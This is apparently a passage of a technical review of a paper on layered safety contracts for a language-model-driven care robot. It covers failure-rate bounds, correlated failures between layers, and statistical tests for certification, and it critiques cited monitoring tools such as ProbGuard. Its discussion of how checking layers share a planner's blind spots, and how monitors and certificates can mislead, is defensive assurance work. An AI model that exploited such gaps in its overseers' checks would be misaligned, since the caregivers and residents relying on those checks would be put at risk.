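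The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how correlated failures affect risk. According to its discussion of open problems, they make the estimates too pessimistic, but according to its appendix, a higher co-failure rate increases the true risk. The first account is right for layers in series with fixed success rates. If each pair of layers fails together in 3% of runs instead of 2%, the bounds on the chance of a safe run rise from 0.81–0.83 to 0.83–0.85, because the same number of layer failures occurs in fewer runs.

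The appendix's warning would be correct for spare barriers, which protect nobody when they all fail at once. It can also be correct for layers in series if a shared fault adds new failures. Suppose the layers are independent at first, and then a bad update to a shared language model makes all three fail together in an extra 1% of runs. Co-failures rise, but the chance of a safe run falls from 0.787 to 0.779 because each layer's own success rate has dropped, not because the failures coincide. Runs with several failures may also do more harm. A robot that goes to the wrong room, in the dark, with a faulty distance limit is worse than a robot with just one of these problems.

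Putting an upper limit on how often the functional and user layers fail together can't raise the floor of 0.770, because B1 already assumes that they never do. Bensalem and colleagues hope to raise the floor this way, by giving the functional layer a model of motion that is separate from the language model. Even if the two layers became exactly independent, they would fail together in 0.4% of runs and the floor would rise only to 0.774.

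### Whether a strong layer can make up for a weak one

B1 is a sum, so a gain of two percentage points in one layer offsets a loss of two in another. If the operational layer fell from 0.90 to 0.80, raising each of the other two to 0.985 would bring B1 back to 0.770. The paper's claim that no strengthening of one layer compensates for a gap in another is therefore too strong as a statement about the formulas.

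The user and functional layers can gain at most 5 and 8 points before they are perfect, so together they can offset a loss of up to 13 points. In the paper's example, the operational layer falls to 0.75, a loss of 15 points, which is 2 more than the other layers can offset. With those layers at 0.99, B1 recovers only to 0.73.

B4 works in much the same way. Improvements in the other layers can offset a small loss in one, although Bensalem and colleagues say the loss can't be recovered because the rates are multiplied. If p_O|U fell from 0.94 to 0.90, raising the other two rates to about 0.976 each would restore the total to 0.857. In their example, p_O|U falls to 0.783, so the total can't exceed 0.783 however good the other layers are.

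The care home should set a minimum success rate for each layer as well as for the total. A better argument for this is that the harms from different failures aren't interchangeable. A robot that delivers fewer drinks to the wrong room but runs into more residents could have the same overall figure as before.

### What counts as a success

The success rates in the formulas measure how often a guarantee held, not how often the layer approved a plan. Suppose the planner writes 1,200 plans, and the user layer blocks 200 and approves 1,000, of which 950 meet G_U. The approval rate is 83%, but the success rate among approved plans is 95%. Counting the 200 blocked plans as safe runs, because the robot did nothing, raises the overall figure from 0.826 to 0.855 without changing what the robot does. Any published figure should therefore state whether it is per request or per plan carried out.

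The difference also affects B4. The log records which 1,000 plans the user layer approved, but not which 50 it was wrong about. The operational layer's success rate on all approved plans is p_O, or 0.90, while p_O|U is its success rate on only the 950 plans that were right. To calculate p_O|U, somebody has to check the approved plans afterwards.

A supplier could quote three different rates for the same operational layer on the same 1,000 runs. The layer met its guarantee in 900 of them, a rate of 0.90. Among the 950 runs with a good plan, the rate is 0.916. Delahaye and Caillaud's definition gives 0.92 because it also counts as successes the 20 runs in which the layer failed after a bad plan. In those runs the layer's assumption was false, so it satisfied its contract vacuously.

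The functional layer's rate is similarly ambiguous. Bensalem and colleagues include the blocked delivery point in Room 18 among the reasons for the layer's 8% failure rate. But if the robot stops safely and asks for a new plan, G_F has held and only the delivery has failed.

One factor is missing from the product altogether. The user layer owes G_U only if an authorised person made the request, so a success rate of 0.95 measured on authorised requests doesn't cover stolen logins. If 2% of requests were unauthorised, the contracts would guarantee a safe run in only

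0.98 × 0.857 = 0.84

of all cases. Delahaye and Caillaud have an example with the same structure. Two suppliers deliver parts with levels α and β, and the combined contract assumes that a certain fault never happens. When the designers learn that it can happen, they multiply by a third factor, γ, the chance that the system really meets its goal when the old contract counts as satisfied. The robot would need such a factor for every leftover assumption that its tests had kept true artificially, such as a limit on how fast residents walk.

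### A day of 20 plans

A rate of 0.857 may sound good, but a care robot might carry out 20 plans a day. This is what the different results would mean:

| Chance that a plan is safe | Unsafe plans per day, on average | Days without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.770 (B1) | 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.826 (B3) | 3.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.857 (B4) | 2.9 | 4.6% |
| 0.9995 | 0.01 | 99% |

At a combined success rate of 0.857, only about one day in every three weeks would pass without the robot breaking a guarantee. Many of these breaches would harm nobody, such as driving down a dark, empty corridor.

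The right-hand column assumes that failures on different plans are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, because a broken corridor light affects every trip until someone replaces it. With clustering, the robot would have more days with no failures and more days with many. In the extreme case, every plan would fail on 14.3% of days and no plan would fail on the other days. Clustering doesn't change the averages in the middle column.

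Again assuming independence, each layer could fail only about once in 6,000 plans, or once in 300 days, for 99% of days to pass without an unsafe plan. That is about 300 times less often than the illustrative rate for the user layer and about 600 times less often than the illustrative rate for the operational layer.

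## Measuring each layer's success rate

Building a layer that fails only once in 6,000 plans is hard, and so is showing that a layer fails that rarely. The success rates in the formulas have to come from tests, which establish less than one might expect.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose the robot completes N independent runs and keeps its guarantees in all of them. If its true failure rate were ε, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − ε)^N. A tester who wants confidence 1 − β can rule out every rate for which this chance is below β. The largest rate left is

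ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

Damera and colleagues prove this bound for their warehouse robot. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), it gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Days at 20 plans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 59 | 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 300 |

The top row is the warehouse test, where a controller that passed all 30 ordinary runs could still fail almost one run in ten. The bottom row is the rate at which 99% of days in the care home would pass without an unsafe plan. If a record contains failures, the tester needs a longer formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. One failure in 30 runs raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%.

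The tester also has to notice failures. If a nurse reviews the runs and catches only 80% of the failures, 299 clean reviews rule out a true failure rate of 1.25% or more, not 1% or more.

To test the three layers separately, the tester can split the 5% chance of error evenly, so that β is 0.05/3 for each layer. Each layer then needs 408 runs without a failure to bound its failure rate at 1%. Adding the three bounds gives a failure rate of at most 3% for the whole robot, even if the layers' failures are related.

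Testing the complete robot takes fewer runs than testing each layer separately. A tester who checks all three guarantees on every run needs only 99 clean runs for the same 3% bound, and 408 would lower it to 0.7%. Separate tests make sense when one layer is easy to test, as the user layer is because it needs no robot, or when only one layer has changed. But each layer must then receive the same mix of inputs in testing as in service.

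### Why a robot's runs aren't independent

Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard bounds don't apply to these robots, partly because each step of a run depends on earlier steps. That would matter if the success rates were based on steps, but each layer's rate is a share of whole runs. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that a language model may write different plans for the same request. This variation alone doesn't invalidate the bounds, because runs with different results can still be independent, like throws of a die.

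The main difficulty is that runs may depend on each other. For example, failures may cluster after a corridor light breaks. In the extreme case from the previous section, every plan fails on some days and none fail on the others. Then 300 runs without a failure over 15 days count as only 15 observations, and up to 18% of days could still be bad.

Statisticians describe this loss with a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of runs needed. It is 20 in the extreme case. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured design effects of only 1.00 to 1.16 for software agents. But a program had generated each of their tasks separately, whereas a care home's tasks come from the same few residents and corridors.

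Conditions can also undergo lasting changes, so runs without failures in July are weak evidence about dark afternoons in December. A new version of the language model has a similar effect. Bensalem and colleagues would keep the contracts after an update but estimate every rate again. This includes the rates for the lower layers, because the new planner sends them different plans. A proof about the distance barrier remains valid if it covers every possible command. If the supplier updated the model every three months, the robot would complete about 1,800 plans with each version, enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.17% but not one of 0.05%.

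### Statistics for dependent runs

Martingale bounds don't require independence. Let q_t be the chance that run t fails, given everything that has happened before it. Imagine a score that starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by e^(q_t), and a failure sets it to zero. Because

(1 − q_t) × e^(q_t) ≤ 1

the score never grows on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After N clean runs, the score is e raised to the sum of all the q_t. With 95% confidence, this sum is therefore below ln 20, or about 3, and the average q_t is below 3/N. For a bound of 1%, the tester needs 300 clean runs, just one more than with independent runs.

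However, the care home wants to know how often future plans will fail, and this average can understate that. Suppose the robot has only good days and bad days. Once the first plan of the day has gone well, the chance of failure is zero until the next morning. Over 15 days, only the 15 morning values contribute to the sum, and a sum of 3 allows each of them to be 20%. The average over all 300 runs is still 1%, but one future plan in five could fail.

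Bensalem and colleagues also suggest bounds for mixing processes, in which the influence of past events fades over time. To use these bounds, the tester has to know how fast that influence fades.

Anytime-valid tests solve a different problem, which is that testers may stop when the results look good. Suppose a tester restarts the count after each failure and stops after 299 successful runs in a row. A robot that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass, after about 1,900 runs on average.

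An anytime-valid test works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of success is never above 99%. The tester starts with one unit of play money. With one reasonable choice of bet, each clean run multiplies the money by 1.008 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can check the total after every run and issue a certificate as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 373 clean runs, and one failure adds about 200 more. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 series of 500 runs with a success rate exactly at the limit. With each of six bet sizes, the test wrongly issued a certificate in fewer than 5% of the series.

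They say that this test needs no independence assumption, which is true only because the claim is about the chance of success given past runs, not the overall success rate. In their example, a single coin toss decides whether every run succeeds or every run fails, so the overall success rate is 50%. A test meant to certify an overall rate above 50% then issues a certificate half the time instead of 5% of the time. The certificate also never expires. The researchers fed 340 failures in a row to a process that had already passed, and it stayed certified, as the theory requires. A certified robot had a chance of success above 99% at some point, but its chance may be lower now.

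Conformal prediction, the method behind the alarm threshold in SAFE, normally assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. A newer version allows for drift by letting the designer give recent runs more weight, but the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the old runs differ from the new one. If the loss is at most 3 percentage points, a 90% guarantee becomes 87%. Someone has to justify the 3 points, and last summer's data can't be used to determine how different this winter will be. The method also gives a limit on a value for the next case, such as its risk score, rather than a failure rate.

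Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods copes with changing conditions, different kinds of layer and shared failures all at once.

### One language model in several places

A care robot might use one language model to write plans, check them and interpret camera images. If the model misinterprets "thickened water", it may make the same error in all three roles.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together. Each task came from retail or finance, for example applying a refund policy, and an ordinary program scored the answers. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small (24B) and passed its work to the second. Each row covers 6,000 tasks, and the last column is calculated from the two failure rates:

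| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, out of tasks where either fails | Same figure if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 24% |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 28% |
| Another company's model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.5% | 23% |

The middle row has the lowest overlap mainly because the smaller model often fails when the other model doesn't. On a measure that accounts for this, the two bottom rows don't clearly differ, so choosing a model from another company brought no reliable benefit beyond that of choosing a different model.

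Some of the overlap must come from passing the work on, since the second agent seems to inherit much of its success or failure from the first. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks, and the same Mistral model in second place failed on 5.9%, down from 37.2%. In a cleaner comparison, where the agents couldn't see each other's work, two copies of Mistral still overlapped in 83% to 85% of failures. For another pair in the same design, replacing one copy with a different company's model reduced the overlap from 83% to 64%. That is still high, perhaps because some tasks are hard for every model. These are small models working on office tasks, so the figures may not carry over to a robot.

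For layers in series, this overlap makes multiplying their success rates too pessimistic. In the top row, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while the product is 38%. Assuming independence is too optimistic for spares. A second copy that could rescue the first would cut the failure rate from 39.4% to only 36.3%, while independence would give 14.6%.

The planner and the user layer are spares in this sense, since a bad plan reaches the robot only if the planner writes it and the user layer's check misses it. Suppose the planner writes 100 bad plans in 1,000. A check that catches 90% of them lets 10 through. A check that shares most of the planner's blind spots might let 80 through, even though it could catch 90% of another planner's bad plans. A tester should therefore measure the user layer on the mistakes of the planner it will supervise.

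Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, but expect some shared failures to remain because the models learn from similar data and all the layers work on the same plan. They also suggest building the distance barrier from a separate model of the robot's motion. A language model that misreads a request then can't corrupt the barrier's braking distance. But the barrier may rely on the same camera as the operational layer, so a dirty lens could still make both fail. The barrier also can't detect that the robot is in the wrong room.

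A standard statistical model of how the layers fail together can be badly wrong, as Bhardwaj and colleagues show with an artificial three-part system. The system's individual and pairwise success rates matched the fitted model exactly, but all three parts succeeded together less often than the model implied. A supposed 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 runs each and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the bound tighter around the wrong value.

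Their alternative is to calculate the worst case among all patterns of failures that fit the measured rates. For four copies of one model on 717 tasks, the success rates of single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and counting those tasks directly would have guaranteed about 50%. So it is better to test the layers together whenever possible.

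### Three attempts to estimate such rates

Bensalem and colleagues cite three projects that assign probabilities to the behaviour of agents or robots. None of the results described here comes from a physical robot.

They call *ScenicProver* the closest blueprint for their own problem. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, simulated tests and suppliers' promises into one lower bound. Its rule for joining parts adds up the possible failures, as B1 does. It also multiplies the confidence levels, which requires independent pieces of evidence.

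Their first example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. It takes the middle value of three distance readings. The supplier of the radar guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the supplier of the laser sensor does so in clear air. Both conditions hold in 35% of situations, where a proof replaces testing. The second example is a drone that follows a wall in the wind, with 53% of situations covered in this way. Each method had eight hours of simulation:

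| System | Guaranteed success, testing everything | Guaranteed success, with proofs and promises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The drone's figures fit the zero-failure bound well. About 1,770 clean flights would give 99.61%, and skipping 53% of the situations has the same effect as running 2.1 times as many flights, which gives almost exactly 99.81%. The car's improvement must have another source, because 15 minutes of testing with the suppliers' promises gave a better result than eight hours without them. Much of that improvement probably comes from trusting the promises instead of measuring the sensors.

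The car's "learned" camera returned the true distance with random noise added, and neither system used a language model. The simulator draws each situation independently, so the runs meet the basic assumption by design. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts*, the 2026 paper that preceded the work by Bhardwaj and colleagues, deals with software agents. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if it has a probability of at least p of never breaking a hard rule during the session, and also a probability of at least p of recovering within k steps whenever its compliance with the soft rules falls more than δ below full. Bensalem and colleagues misread 1 − δ as a level of confidence, but δ measures how far compliance may fall before the agent must recover. They also report that the contracts revealed 5.2 to 6.8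 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This count of detected problems can't be converted into a success rate for a layer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* combines agents by multiplying their success rates, which assumes independence, and the later paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues was written to test that assumption.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly Pro2Guard, estimates risk during a run. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each combination of facts to the next. The monitor then calculates the chance that the current run stays safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

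They tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an old model:

| Response when predicted safety falls below 90% | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |

They also tested it in a driving simulator, on software that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in safe scenarios. At 70%, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

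The monitor may be useful, but its probabilities aren't reliable enough to certify a layer. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. They would have needed 185 to 1,016 driving runs to get within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, and 530 to about 100,000 household runs for a stronger guarantee. A 10-point margin is wide for a layer that is supposed to fail 5% of the time. For the household tasks, they added one imaginary observation to every possible step. If the robot has been in a state 30 times and there are three possible next states, a step it never took gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. If those 30 visits were independent, the zero-failure bound would allow a probability as high as 9.5%. For driving, they used the raw frequencies, so a step missing from the data gets a probability of zero. The method also assumes that the current facts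 contain everything relevant about the past. If those facts leave out how long the stove has been on, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many runs are used.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state these limits openly, which seems to be less common than it should be. Bensalem and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of cyber-physical systems, *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, as finding that assumptions are typically informal, and that researchers write some as certainties and others as probabilities. Guarantees that rest on one of each kind are hard to combine. If one paper assumes that the light sensor is never off by more than 15 lux and another assumes this only 99% of the time, the joint guarantee has to allow for the remaining 1%.

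### Where 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 come from

Bensalem and colleagues cite two systems to support the user layer's 0.95. ShieldAgent, which checks agents that use websites, found 90.1% of the rules that applied. AgentSpec, a language for writing safety rules, prevented every hazardous action in tests with household agents and over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code. The household result is more relevant, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that AgentSpec depends on rules that people write by hand for particular tasks. None of these results measures whether a plan does what the caregiver asked.

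These figures are also shares of rules or dangers, not of approved plans. Suppose a check catches 90.1% of bad plans and approves all the good ones. If 100 of the planner's 1,000 plans are bad, about 98.9% of the approved plans are good. If 500 are bad, only 91% of the approved plans are good. The same check could therefore justify a p_U of 0.99 or 0.91, depending on the planner.

The operational layer's success rate of 0.90 is based on OffTopicEval, which tested chatbots, not a robot's view of its surroundings. A care home could measure this rate fairly cheaply, at least for the lighting condition, by putting a calibrated light meter in the corridor and comparing its reading with the layer's verdict on each trip, over enough days to include some dark ones.

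For the functional layer's 0.92, Bensalem and colleagues cite SAFER and two papers on barriers with probabilistic guarantees. SAFER counted violations in written plans, and its barriers were demonstrated on real arms only once. Bensalem and colleagues cite the other two papers only to show that such bounds exist, not for a failure rate. SAGE-LLM, which they cite elsewhere, is a closer match because its simulated drone stayed out of danger in 92% of episodes. But that drone was chasing another drone, so the result is weak evidence about an arm that hands a glass to someone in bed. To measure the arm's success rate, a tester would need the real arm, a dummy that moves the way residents do, and a force sensor that isn't part of the robot.
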